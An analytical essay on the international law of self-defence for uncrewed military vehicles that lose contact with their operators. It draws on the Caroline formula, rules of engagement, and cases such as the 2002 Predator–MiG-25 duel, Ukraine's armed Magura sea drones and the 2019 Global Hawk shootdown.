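# Self-defence by uninhabited vehicles that have lost contact with their operators

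## The question and the rules of self-defence behind it

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, vessel or ground vehicle with nobody aboard; many writers call it unmanned or uncrewed. The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* (2020) divides these vehicles into those steered remotely by an operator, those run by an autonomous system, and those that combine the two. Armed forces already put weapons on them. While the radio link works, an operator can check the sensor data and order the vehicle to fire or hold its fire. The question is whether the vehicle should use force to save itself when the link fails and its sensors register something that may be an attack, and whether it may do so before the other side has fired.

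Suppose a robot patrol boat about the length of a bus is working alone in international waters. It carries a machine gun and a few small missiles that can hit other missiles. The two states that share that sea are quarrelling but not at war. Somebody is jamming the boat's radio and satellite links, so its operators ashore can't see what is happening or send it orders. An armed craft with a crew of six turns towards the boat and approaches at forty knots. The craft has a right to sail there, since no state has sovereignty over those waters. Its fast approach is not yet an attack, but may be the start of one.

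What the boat does next depends on what its owners have set it to do. It could:

- turn away and run;
- warn the craft by radio, siren, lights or a warning shot;
- jam the craft's radar;
- shoot down a missile that the craft has launched;
- fire at the craft.

Running away and making a radio call involve no force. A warning shot is a signal and is meant to hit nothing. Jamming is harder to classify. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) puts electronic warfare among information operations, well away from its rules on self-defence. (Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted the handbook, which is a menu of model rules.) Shooting down the missile is plainly force, but it is used against a machine and after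 the other side has attacked.

Firing at the craft would probably kill some of its crew, and the timing of that fire matters a great deal. If the craft has already opened fire, the boat's fire is reactive. If the craft has not fired but has its gun trained on the boat and seems seconds from shooting, the boat's fire is pre-emptive, meaning that it responds to an attack that seems imminent but has not begun. If the boat sinks a craft lying at anchor because it is expected to attack next week, that is preventive force, which is used against a threat expected later.

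Reactive force is harder to distinguish from pre-emptive force once a first shot has missed. Waters, in *Taking the first hit?*, an essay for the Australian navy, imagines a frigate off Yemen. A jet launches a missile, which fails to lock on and passes astern. The jet then turns back towards the ship with its fire-control radar, which aims weapons, switched on. This could be one attack still in progress or a second attack that is only imminent. More generally, Deeks (2015) argues in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* that a state answering a completed attack is also making a prediction, because force is necessary only if the attacker can strike again and intends to. The earlier attack makes that prediction considerably more reliable.

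Uninhabited vehicles can lose contact with their operators because sea water absorbs most radio signals, hills block them, and distance weakens them. An enemy can also jam them, and Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, expects that an enemy may well attack military communications early in a conflict. A remotely piloted Predator drone depends on a satellite link to an air base in Nevada. An autonomous weapon system, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, can fight without a link, and Leys sees much of its military value in that ability. Because links can fail, engineers have to decide beforehand on a vehicle's lost-link behaviour, which is what it does when contact ends. It may return to base, wait at a fixed point, carry on with the task, or shut down. None of these settings by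 itself determines whether the vehicle should shoot, so somebody also has to decide that before the link is lost.

### The state, the unit and the person

The law on self-defence works at three levels, and the patrol boat fits none of them neatly.

The highest level of self-defence is that of the state. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 keeps an exception, "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defense", which applies "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". "Individual" here means one state acting alone. Waters reads it as the source of a soldier's personal right to defend himself, but the wording concerns attacks on member states. According to Cole and colleagues, the decision to invoke national self-defence stays with the highest levels of government in practice. A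 ship's captain does not make this decision, so a boat's software certainly should not.

The next level below the state is the unit, such as a ship, an aircraft or a platoon. Unit self-defence is the commander's authority to defend the unit, and usually other units of the same nation, against an attack or an imminent attack. Some nations treat it only as a right, while others, including the United States, also treat it as an obligation. At the level below the unit, an individual soldier or sailor may defend himself or herself and, under some national laws, other people. Cole and colleagues include a further level, the protection of people outside the force, such as civilians of another country, which only some nations allow.

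The empty boat does not fit easily into this scheme. It is not a person, and an attack on it may be too small to count as an armed attack on the state. The unit level looks closest, but unit self-defence belongs to a commander, and this commander is ashore and cannot see what is happening around the boat. Whether the boat is a warship is also unsettled. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The University of Queensland group expects the practice of states to settle, over time, what the crew requirement means for a vessel without a crew.

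Both sides can quote the Sanremo handbook. Its glossary counts the defence of property as self-defence, and an attack on designated property as a hostile act. But its model rule for units permits deadly force to protect property only where the damage is likely to create an imminent threat to life. A separate series of rules covers property whose loss endangers nobody. I do not infer from this that the boat must never shoot.

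Even setting aside the moral difference between defending a life and defending a vessel, the owners of an uninhabited boat cannot rely on the rule that protects a ship with two hundred sailors. They need a specific rule for the boat.

### Hostile acts, hostile intent and the limits on a reply

A unit has the right to use force in self-defence when it faces a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own forces or property, such as a missile already in flight. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent hostile act, which the defender has to infer from behaviour, such as a gun swinging round to point at the boat.

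Cole and colleagues list behaviour that may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances: aiming weapons, taking up an attack profile, closing to weapon release range, illuminating the other side with radar or a laser designator, passing on targeting information, and laying mines. They also list ways a force can, if it has time, find out what the other side intends: asking by radio, warning, signalling, firing warning shots, or changing course and speed to see whether the other vessel follows.

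Radar illumination is on both lists. A boat that switches on its fire-control radar to test the craft's intentions has, by the same handbook, given the craft's crew a reason to think the boat is about to fire. Waters similarly observes that a captain and his opponent may be looking for much the same signs in each other. If both vessels have crews, someone can explain by radio, but the jammed patrol boat may not be able to.

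Even in response to a hostile act or hostile intent, force must be necessary and proportionate. Necessity requires that alternatives short of force have run out, do not exist, or would not be enough to protect the unit. If the patrol boat can outrun the craft, firing at it is hard to call necessary. Proportionality requires that the nature, duration and scope of the force not exceed what the defence needs, so a boat that can stop the attack by shooting down the missile has a weaker case for sinking the craft as well. (The law of war has a different rule of the same name, which weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage.) Cole and colleagues also call for a warning first where time allows, and for the least harmful measure that would be effective. The authority to use force ends when the hostile act or hostile intent does, for example when the craft breaks off and no longer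 threatens the boat.

Imminence is the condition for acting first, and lawyers disagree about it more than about anything else in the subject.

### The Caroline formula

The usual statement of imminence comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the Caroline. In December 1837 it was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada, who held Navy Island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December a British party under Captain Andrew Drew crossed to the American side, seized the steamer, set it alight and sent it towards the falls. According to Waters, two Americans died, but the details call for some caution because Watt (1931) complained in *The case of Alexander McLeod* that numerous writers had got the facts wrong.

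Britain pleaded self-defence. In April 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive" after crossing the border. Lawyers derive the requirements of necessity and proportionality from this exchange, and the requirement of imminence from the word "instant".

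The formula reflects its origin. Webster was writing for the injured side, and he set a standard he thought Britain would fail to meet. The burden of proof falls on whoever used force. He was writing about a planned raid into the territory of a state at peace with Britain, where the raiders had time to think, not about a captain facing an incoming missile. It is doubtful that the raid itself met the standard. Opinion at the time split, often along national lines, and *The Merits of the Case*, a study of the dispute, quotes a late twentieth-century historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements. Deeks cites the political scientist Michael Doyle's broader complaint that virtually no use of force in history has met them.

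So the formula is very strict for states, and some governments and scholars want to loosen it. It suits small encounters better, because a crew that sees a missile launcher being aimed at it from close range may really have no moment for deliberation. Waters, following the Australian lawyer Dale Stephens, treats Webster's words as the time limit on unit self-defence. Leys considers what "no moment for deliberation" could mean for software that decides in milliseconds.

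Lawyers dispute how much of Webster's rule survived the Charter, which came a century later. The strict reading of Article 51 allows a state to use force only once an armed attack has occurred. Sabouri defends that reading in an e-Note that uses the 2003 Iraq War as its case. Deeks gives the reasons behind it: a clear rule is better than a vague one, threats that have not yet materialised should go to the Security Council, and if each side may strike first, each has a reason to strike before the other does. But even Ian Brownlie, a leading defender of the strict reading, conceded that a state may sometimes use force against an apparently offensive operation before it has resulted in an attack.

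The opposing school relies on the word "inherent". It argues that the Charter preserved an existing right, and that this was Webster's version, which allowed force against an imminent attack. Deeks reports that many international actors are comfortable with this and that the strict reading now appears to be a minority view. A panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 accepted that a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, favours requiring a specific attack that is about to occur, because the longer a defender waits, the more the other side reveals its intentions and the fewer mistakes the defender makes. This is the most useful argument in the debate for the patrol boat, which can wait longer than a crewed boat because it has no one aboard to protect.

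The terms used in this debate are confused, as Deeks acknowledges. In her usage, self-defence is "anticipatory" when a state halts an imminent attack and is virtually certain of its time, place and author. It is "pre-emptive" when the state uses force against a tangible course of action that it thinks will shortly turn into an attack, and "preventive" when the force is against a serious future threat with no clear time or place. Leys adopts her terms. The force called pre-emptive in the patrol-boat example, where the gun is trained and the shot seems seconds away, is therefore anticipatory in Deeks's and Leys's usage. The cases Deeks calls pre-emptive, in which the attack is near but not yet imminent, count as preventive if threats are divided only into imminent and later ones. Neither Leys nor the Sanremo drafters base a right to fire on such threats.

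### Whether orders may limit a unit's right to defend itself

Suppose the boat's owners would rather lose it than risk killing six people by mistake. May they order it not to fire? The answer is disputed for a crewed ship.

Waters compares the frigate off Yemen with an Australian corporal in Afghanistan. Gunmen in a truck have shot at the corporal, driven off and turned back towards him with their weapons visible. The corporal may fire regardless of what his rules of engagement provide, because his right to self-defence is personal. The frigate's captain is in almost the same position but has to check his orders first. Under the Australian doctrine that Waters describes, the right of unit self-defence exists unless the rules of engagement or a superior modify it. According to the Australian navy's own manual of international law, however, nobody may suspend that right, and a captain need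 not wait to be hit before responding.

Waters wants the doctrine changed, and several lawyers support him. According to Waters, Mark Maxwell argues for keeping rules about accomplishing a mission clearly separate from rules about self-defence. Stephens holds that the right of self-defence is independent of both Article 51 and the rules of engagement. Ivan Shearer is more guarded. He says that outside instructions can never regulate self-defence in principle but may do so in practice, and he worries that captains preoccupied with their rules of engagement will react too late. Waters saw something similar when he taught warfare officers. He found it hard to invent a threat bad enough to make his students fire; they would take the first hit and then ask for wider authority. This is one teacher's recollection, but it is some evidence that written limits can change what people do under pressure.

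A deeper disagreement concerns where the right of unit self-defence comes from. If it derives from the state's right of national self-defence, the state may presumably decline to use it and order its ships accordingly. Waters reports that the scholar Boddens-Hosang accepts this derivation but still thinks unit self-defence applies regardless of the rules of engagement, so that conclusion does not necessarily follow. Charles Trumbull rejects the link altogether. States must report acts of national self-defence to the Security Council, and they can also respond later than a unit can. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 on 7 October, but a captain under fire could not justify such a delay.

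The Nicaragua case makes the link even more awkward. The International Court of Justice held that only attacks of a certain "scale and effects" justify national self-defence, and it classed lesser clashes as frontier incidents. If a unit's right came from Article 51 alone, a patrol caught in a frontier incident would have no right to shoot back, which Stephens thinks absurd. The loss of one small boat with nobody aboard looks much like a frontier incident. Any right to defend it would then have to come from the unit level or from specific orders.

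Cole and colleagues were writing for nations that disagree, and they leave the disagreement unresolved. They assume that nothing limits unit self-defence unless a rule expressly does, but they also supply rules that a nation can use to limit it, including one that permits only non-deadly force. In their guidance on escalation, they state that rules of engagement do not limit the right of self-defence, then in the next sentence make the use of force subject to any limits in those rules.

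The dispute matters less for the patrol boat than for the frigate. Waters's argument rests on sailors whom a policy might send to their deaths, and the patrol boat has no sailors aboard. Even someone who thinks the right of self-defence is inherent can accept that its holder may choose not to use it. The American view that self-defence is also a duty is harder to reconcile with an order to hold fire, though that duty may not apply to a boat without a crew.

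### Crisis and war

All of this assumes that the two states are at peace. Cole and colleagues explain that in peacetime, armed forces may use force in self-defence, to enforce the law, or on a mission that a higher authority, such as the Security Council or their own government, has specifically authorised. For a boat on an ordinary patrol, self-defence is almost the only one of these grounds available.

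In an armed conflict, by contrast, commanders may have authority to attack enemy forces simply because they are enemy forces. If the approaching craft belongs to the enemy's navy, it is a lawful target whether it is attacking, retreating or at anchor, and the distinctions between reactive, pre-emptive and preventive force lose most of their legal importance. The attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must not attack people who are out of the fight. Self-defence remains available in war, but it adds little against an enemy that commanders may attack anyway. It still matters when the craft is neutral or unidentified.

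The claim of self-defence therefore matters most in peacetime and in a crisis, which Leys defines as a period of heightened tension and increased military activity before either side has launched an armed attack on the other. A mistake is also most serious then, because it can start a war that both sides were trying to avoid. Leys limits his legal analysis to this period and leaves out the use of force in a continuing conflict, which the law of war governs.

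A vehicle without a link may lack the information to tell one situation from the other. Leys compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, where British troops attacked Andrew Jackson's forces on 8 January 1815, when neither side knew that their governments had already signed a peace treaty. His modern example is a type of American naval mine that detects a submarine, classifies it and releases a torpedo. Suppose a navy lays such a weapon in a shipping lane during a war and then loses contact with it. The two sides later agree a ceasefire, and an enemy warship relying on the ceasefire sails within range.

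## Uninhabited vehicles that shot at their attackers: a Predator in 2002 and Ukraine's sea drones

Uninhabited vehicles have shot at crewed aircraft that were hunting them, once over Iraq in 2002 and several times over the Black Sea since 2024. Remote operators controlled the vehicles in all of these fights. The accounts show what those operators had to notice and decide, which a vehicle without a link would have to do itself.

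### The Predator and the MiG-25

After the Gulf War of 1991, American and British aircraft patrolled two no-fly zones over Iraq, where they barred Iraqi aircraft. Iraq shot at the patrolling aircraft, including the Predator, a slow propeller-driven reconnaissance drone. *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002) lists two Predators that Iraqi ground fire brought down in 2001 and a third that it probably brought down.

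Iraqi jets came after the drones too. In CBS News' *Pilotless Warriors Soar To Success* (2003), Major Mark Lilly, a Predator controller, says that the Air Force was "baiting" the jets by flying Predators over southern Iraq and having them flee when the jets took off. Meanwhile the Air Force took 91 days to certify the Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile, for use on the Predator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) says the missile was for defence against Iraqi fighters. Lilly puts the emphasis elsewhere, saying that the Air Force sent up a Predator with Stingers and that this one "didn't run away".

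On 23 December 2002, that Predator was on a reconnaissance flight over southern Iraq when a MiG-25, a very fast Iraqi fighter, turned to attack it. CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* describes the video from the drone. The MiG appears as a white blip. It fires a missile, the Predator fires a Stinger back, and the smoke trails pass each other. The Stinger falls short, and the Iraqi missile hits the Predator. According to Lilly, the MiG's missile had diverted the Stinger's heat seeker.

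If CBS News read the video correctly, the Predator fired second. The War Zone's *Yes, the MQ-9 can defend itself with air-to-air missiles* (2023) gives the same order of events. It adds that the Predator had turned towards the MiG, and that the MiG fired from too far away for the Stinger to lock on to it. The writer was repeating what he had heard, so these details are less reliable. All of these accounts are American, and American officials were not forthcoming at first. On the day of the shootdown, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said only that they assumed Iraq had shot the drone down, and General Richard Myers called it "a lucky shot". Rhem's official report of their remarks does not mention the Stingers. CNN (2002) reported a week later, citing unnamed sources, that some Predators carried them.

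It is harder to establish who decided to fire. Crews flew Predators from a trailer, and since September 2001 a satellite relay had allowed the trailer to be in the United States. None of these accounts gives this crew's location, the link it used, whether it needed permission to shoot, or how long the fight lasted. The War Zone mentions a slight time lag and a "soda-straw" view for pilots of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, and the Predator's crew is unlikely to have had a better picture.

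Waiting for the first shot was dangerous here because the Stinger had a shorter range than the Iraqi missile. By the time the crew could be certain of an attack, that missile was already in flight, and even a direct hit on the MiG might not have stopped it. To save the drone, the crew would have needed to leave early, fire before the MiG did, or shoot down the missile.

Air & Space Forces Magazine nevertheless counts the loss as a kind of success, because Iraqi jets, apparently deterred, made no further attacks on Predators. The evidence for deterrence is thin, since the invasion of Iraq began less than three months later and Pentagon officials were still telling CBS News in January that the Iraqis hoped to shoot down another Predator.

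### The Magura boats

The Magura is a small, fast, uncrewed Ukrainian boat. Group 13, a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence service, first used it as a one-way weapon, packed with explosives and steered into Russian ships. In 2024 Russia began sending helicopters and warplanes to find and destroy the boats. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025), Group 13 then received orders to hunt the aircraft as well. Engineers put a machine-gun turret on one model and air-to-air missiles on others. Oleniak's *Ukraine's intelligence chief reveals details of Russian Mi-8 destruction by naval drone* quotes the service's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, as saying that the boats had hit several aircraft by the end of 2024, but that those aircraft had all made it back to the coast.

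The first kill came on 31 December 2024 off Cape Tarkhankut in Crimea. *Defence Intelligence reveals details of Ukraine's historic destruction of two Russian helicopters* (Romanenko, 2025) reports the account that the unit's commander, callsign Thirteen, gave on Ukrainian television. The boats usually hid from aircraft, but on this mission they were looking for them. "We were spotted," he said. "We started working." At one point three helicopters were close by, with Sukhoi jets also in the area. Thirteen said that an operator who sees a helicopter on the boat's camera needs about a minute to get into a good position and strike. Kyiv Post quotes him as saying the first launch was a direct hit. The Russian crew released decoys before the helicopter fell into the sea.

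Thirteen mentions no Russian shot before that launch, so the Ukrainians apparently fired first, at aircraft whose crews probably meant to destroy the boats. The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drone Shoots Down Helicopter With Surface-to-Air Missile* describes Russia's use of attack helicopters to intercept sea drones before they could reach their targets, though the Mi-8 that the boats met was on patrol. If spotting a boat normally led to an attack on it, the fire was pre-emptive in the ordinary sense, but shooting at aircraft was also the purpose of the trip.

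Ukraine first claimed to have destroyed one helicopter and damaged another, then to have destroyed two and damaged a third. Crimea Platform's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reports the Destruction of a Russian Helicopter* quotes a radio intercept in which the pilot of a damaged Russian helicopter reports a launch from the water, although Ukraine released the recording. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukrainian Maritime Drone Takes Down Two Russian Mi-8 Helicopters Near Crimea*, adds that Russian Telegram channels confirmed the losses, and that a Russian serviceman who runs one of them wrote of "crews" in the plural. The loss of two helicopters is therefore fairly well supported, but Thirteen is the only source for the sequence of events.

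The fighter jets are a less certain case. On 2 May 2025, three Maguras met Russian Su-30s during what Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in historic strike* (2025) describes as a drone strike on the naval base at Novorossiysk. Budanov told The War Zone that two of the boats fired and brought down two jets (*Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, 2025). A civilian ship picked up the first crew, and the second crew died, according to early reports. Only the first shoot-down is on video, Russian channels admitted only one loss, and The War Zone could not verify the claim. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, concludes that the boats shot down at least one jet, which seems right.

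In his account, Budanov did not say who saw whom first, how long the engagement took, or whether the jets had fired. The Russian commentator Vladislav Shurygin wrote that the Ukrainians had "lured it out and caught it". Another Russian channel complained about having to send planes to fire cannons at boats, which suggests that the jets were there to attack the Maguras, though the Ukrainians could also have lured them.

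In The War Zone's *AIM-9X Being Used By Ukraine's Drone Boats To Engage Russian Jets*, Budanov says that a Magura fired at two Su-30s in another engagement on 6 June. The first jet released flares and got away. The boat fired its second missile at the other jet and began to withdraw. A day later, Budanov still did not know whether that jet had come down.

NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024) describes Thirteen driving a Magura around a lake from a console on the shore. In combat the operators work from much further away and can change a boat's target during a mission, as they did in February 2024 when new intelligence placed a Russian landing ship close to their boats. Neither Thirteen nor Budanov has named the link between operator and boat in these interviews, but Budanov listed the command and control system first among the things he wanted to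 improve in the next model.

### The same fights without the link

If jamming had cut off the Predator or the Maguras a few minutes before the aircraft appeared, fighting as the operators did would have required the vehicle to detect the aircraft, identify it, judge what its pilot intended, choose a weapon or some other response, and determine when to stop.

Most vehicles that lost contact today would fail before they could fight. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the operator link as the critical weakness of today's drones, ground robots and sea drones, most of which crash or drift off course without it. The paper reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a system that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. That is not quite consistent with its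 later description of Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. It treats one Russian drone as the closest anyone has come, and drones that choose targets without a link certainly exist.

Detection is the easiest step to hand over to the vehicle. The Predator and the first Magura both had the enemy on camera. But a camera has to be pointing the right way, and operators may also get warnings from other aircraft, ships or intelligence. According to The War Zone's account of the 2002 duel, MiGs tended to come when American radar planes were not covering the area. A vehicle that has lost its link gets no such warnings even when radar planes are covering the area.

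Identification is harder, because software that recognises the shape of a helicopter still has to work out whose it is and whether it is on a rescue flight. A weapon's own seeker helps little with this. The Stinger was built to home on heat, and with two hot objects in front of it, it went for the wrong one. The Black Sea also has civilian traffic to consider, including the ship that rescued the Su-30 crew.

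Neither CSIS nor the Ukrainian accounts describe a fielded system that infers a pilot's intentions. The boats could do without one in an open war, since Russian military aircraft were lawful targets anyway, but the Predator could not. MiGs had chased Predators before, and the drones had flown away. The encounter on 23 December may at first have looked much like an earlier chase, until the missile was launched. A machine set to fire when a fighter approached would have fired during those earlier chases too.

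The operator has to turn the boat, bring the target into the seeker's view and decide whether to launch, and could instead run or keep quiet. Parts of this are already automatic. The AIM-9X, the Sidewinder model that Budanov says the Maguras use, can lock on to targets well away from where it is pointing, so the boat needs less exact steering. After launch the missile guides itself. A person still decides whether to launch, and Thirteen's estimate of about a minute suggests that a person is fast enough when the link works. These cases therefore give no reason to take the decision away from operators who can still make it.

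The last step, stopping, is easy to neglect because a heat-seeking missile is very hard to call back. In practice, it means not firing the next one. On 6 June the first jet turned away under cover of flares, and if the boat had been relying on self-defence, its authority to fire at that jet would have been coming to an end. The software would have to detect such a withdrawal, which may be difficult. Even with radio intercepts and a day to think, Budanov could not establish what had happened to the second jet.

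A simpler machine, which shoots only at missiles already in flight, could avoid the question of intent. *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) classes missile-defence interceptors as automatic systems, distinct from both remote and autonomous ones. Automatic systems carry out a set function in response to defined inputs and don't interpret context. A defence against missiles would have addressed the actual danger to the Predator. Small interceptors of this kind were still a prospect for drones when The War Zone discussed them in 2023.

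Annett and colleagues also warn that calling a remote system autonomous leads people to overestimate how well it will perform when the enemy blocks its link. Headlines about a Magura shooting down a jet make this mistake easy because they leave out the operator who did it.

### Whether this was self-defence

The Predator has a better claim to self-defence than the sea drones. It was on patrol and, on the best evidence, fired only after the MiG had. *Iraq shoots down unmanned drone*, in the Southeast Missourian, reported that a spokesman for Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, counted the shoot-down among Iraq's "hostile acts". The Americans were willing to use that term, which is familiar from rules of engagement, for an attack on an aircraft with nobody in it.

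But the Predator was flying over Iraq without Iraq's consent, and if Lilly is right, the Air Force had been provoking the jets on purpose. Earlier Predators had survived by fleeing, which weakens the claim that the one that stayed needed to use force. The Air Force could reply that it had no duty to give up a patrol each time a MiG took off. Whether that reply works depends largely on whether the patrol was lawful, which nobody could have determined from the drone's video. Firing also could have killed a pilot to protect only a machine, which the Southeast Missourian reported was worth $3.7 million.

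Ukraine did not need to claim self-defence for its boats, because they were attacking an enemy in an open war. Group 13 has been open about its methods. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a "bully"* (2024), published before the helicopter kills, Thirteen says of the first boat in an attack that "it just has to start a fight". Still, some of the boats' shooting was defensive in a tactical sense. Missile boats kept aircraft away from other boats, and on 6 June a Magura with machine guns guarded the missile boats against Russian patrol craft. Escort ships do much the same for convoys in wartime, but that does not imply that they may open fire in peacetime on whatever comes near.

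The War Zone expected the peacetime rules for Reapers to be stricter, and thought commanders unlikely to let a Reaper fire unless somebody had fired at it first. Reapers had shot down target drones with AIM-9X missiles in tests in 2017 and 2020, but The War Zone found no sign that they carried these missiles on operations.

The attackers are changing too. Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda that Russia had stopped using helicopters against his boats, that its jets now struck from a distance and usually missed, and that small Russian drones had partly taken their place. He has an interest in saying so, though Shurygin also recommended the small drones. Thirteen expects uncrewed boats to fight one another next. A boat that had lost its link could shoot at uncrewed boats without killing anyone, if it could tell them from crewed ones.

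## Uninhabited vehicles attacked without reply, and what that did to the crisis

Unlike the Predator and the Maguras, most uninhabited vehicles cannot shoot at the aircraft hunting them. When someone seizes or destroys a vehicle that cannot shoot back, any force in reply has to come later and from somewhere else, which gives a government time to consider whether a machine is worth fighting over. In three well-known cases the United States decided not to strike back, or at least not straight away. There is good evidence that people are slower to retaliate for a machine than for a pilot, but much less that this calms the crisis as a whole. These cases also cannot show what would have happened if the vehicle had defended itself.

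### A glider, a Global Hawk and a Reaper

In December 2016 a Chinese warship took an underwater glider that an American survey ship, the Bowditch, was operating in international waters in the South China Sea. Lucianna Stamper, a United States Navy lawyer, describes the dispute in *Life, Liberty, and Property?* (Naval Law Review, 2021). China claimed it took the glider to stop it from endangering a ship and its people, and complained about American reconnaissance in "China's water". The Pentagon called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States", meaning one that no other state may seize or search, and demanded it back. Donald Trump, then president-elect, told China to keep it. China returned it after five days.

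Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped create the Pentagon's guidelines on autonomous weapons, gives a different account in *Army of None*, a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name. He says the Chinese apologised and blamed a low-level person who had acted without authority. Both accounts could be true, since governments often explain themselves differently in public and in private. If Scharre's is right, nobody in Beijing had decided to challenge the United States, and an armed glider could not have detected that.

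The second loss was far more expensive. Early on 20 June 2019, local time, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone worth about $176 million, over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said that the drone had entered Iranian airspace, and the United States said that it had stayed in international airspace. Trump, by then president, reportedly ordered strikes on Iran and called them off at an early stage. He said that the expected deaths "would not be proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", and that the absence of a pilot had made a big difference. The United States reportedly carried out cyber operations against Iranian missile launch systems instead.

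On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper in international airspace over the Black Sea and destroyed it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which calls the drone a Predator, reports that the fighter had dumped fuel and flown in front of it. Russia denied that its jets had touched the drone. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force. According to CNAS, the Russian pilot's conduct would have violated the two countries' 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which governs encounters between their ships and aircraft, if the Reaper had carried a crew. That distinction between crewed and uncrewed aircraft is awkward for the United States, which maintains that its drones have all the navigational rights of crewed aircraft.

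### Warship, state aircraft or mere property

Whether a state may use force in response to such a loss depends partly on the vehicle's legal status. For a vessel, the most useful status is that of a warship. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Takeo Imura, a legal adviser in Japan's navy, examines the four conditions that the Convention on the Law of the Sea sets for warships. A warship must be a ship in the legal sense, bear external marks of its nationality, be commanded by an officer, and have a disciplined crew.

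Imura thinks an empty vessel can fairly easily count as a ship and carry the required marks, because treaties define ships broadly and a navy can paint a flag on a hull. The crew requirement is harder to meet, so he looks at why it exists. Until the mid-nineteenth century, governments commissioned privateers, privately owned ships with permission to attack an enemy. Governments did not always control them, and some privateers abused their rights. States abolished the practice in 1856, and in 1907 they agreed conditions under which a merchant ship could become a warship. Those conditions influenced the modern definition. On this reading, the crew requirement exists to ensure discipline, and the people subject to that discipline can work ashore.

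Imura therefore accepts a vessel that operators steer remotely, or one that steers itself while people monitor it and can overrule it. He rejects a vessel that nobody supervises, because it has no crew in any sense and its commander may not know what it is doing. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, are more sceptical. They find it unclear whether these vessels are ships, and unlikely that they can be warships even if they are ships. That does not necessarily make it unlawful to use them in peace or war, but they add that only warships have some wartime powers, such as capturing merchant ships.

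The American position is more generous. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, quote the navy's legal handbook, under which an uncrewed vessel can become a "United States Ship" if an officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". They find that Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also treat uncrewed vessels as ships in at least some situations. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021. These five states are close allies, however, and Fletcher and colleagues concede that there is not yet enough agreement for a rule of customary law.

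On a literal reading of Imura's test, an enemy could strip the patrol boat of its warship status by jamming it, and then attack it. The boat has a crew ashore while its link works, but nobody is steering or supervising it once the link fails. It seems more sensible to ask who commands the boat and who gave it its orders than whether it is receiving a signal at that moment. But the history of privateering gives a reason for caution, since governments wrote these rules to stop armed ships roaming beyond their control.

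The status of drones is easier to settle. The Pentagon classes the drones it operates as military aircraft, and the United States has ratified no treaty that sets qualifications for that label.

A vessel that does not qualify as a warship may still have sovereign immunity, which covers government ships on non-commercial service. The American navy claims this immunity for all its uncrewed craft. Immunity bars other states from arresting or searching the vessel, but it does not authorise shooting at those who try. Fletcher and colleagues think, though, that officers in command, and arguably remote operators, keep a right to protect the property on board. They note that China and Iran have seized American uncrewed vessels and claimed to be acting lawfully. A state that denies that the craft is a vessel can argue that the Convention never protected it.

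### Whether the loss of a machine can be an armed attack

Article 51 allows self-defence against an "armed attack". For most of the Charter's history, there was little reason to ask whether an attack on a machine alone could qualify, because people were nearly always on or near the machine. Stamper draws on a Harvard compilation of the letters that states sent to the Security Council under Article 51 between 1945 and 2018. States often cited destroyed property as a reason for using force, but every such claim also involved a breach of territory or a possible loss of life. The attack on the Global Hawk involved neither, if the aircraft was where the United States said it was.

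The United States treats any unlawful use of force against it as an armed attack. Most other states follow the stricter "scale and effects" test that the International Court of Justice set out in the Nicaragua case. The American position on the Global Hawk became firmer. In July 2019 the US warship Boxer destroyed an Iranian drone that had come close to it. When the United States reported this to the Security Council in August, it described the Global Hawk's loss as one of a "series of escalating hostile acts". In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and its letter to the Council listed the shooting down of the Global Hawk as an armed attack.

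Stamper thinks a state may defend a vehicle like the Global Hawk. Lawyers already accept that warships and military bases abroad represent the state, so an attack on them can be an attack on the state. A navy's uncrewed vessels are also state property and do much of the same work. She adds that Ian Brownlie, who read the Charter strictly, accepted that vessels on the open sea may use proportionate force to repel an attack, whether or not a ship is considered territory. The case is weaker for privately owned vehicles, for which she would consider how close the vehicle's ties to the state are, why the attacker chose it, and whether the attack broke other rules.

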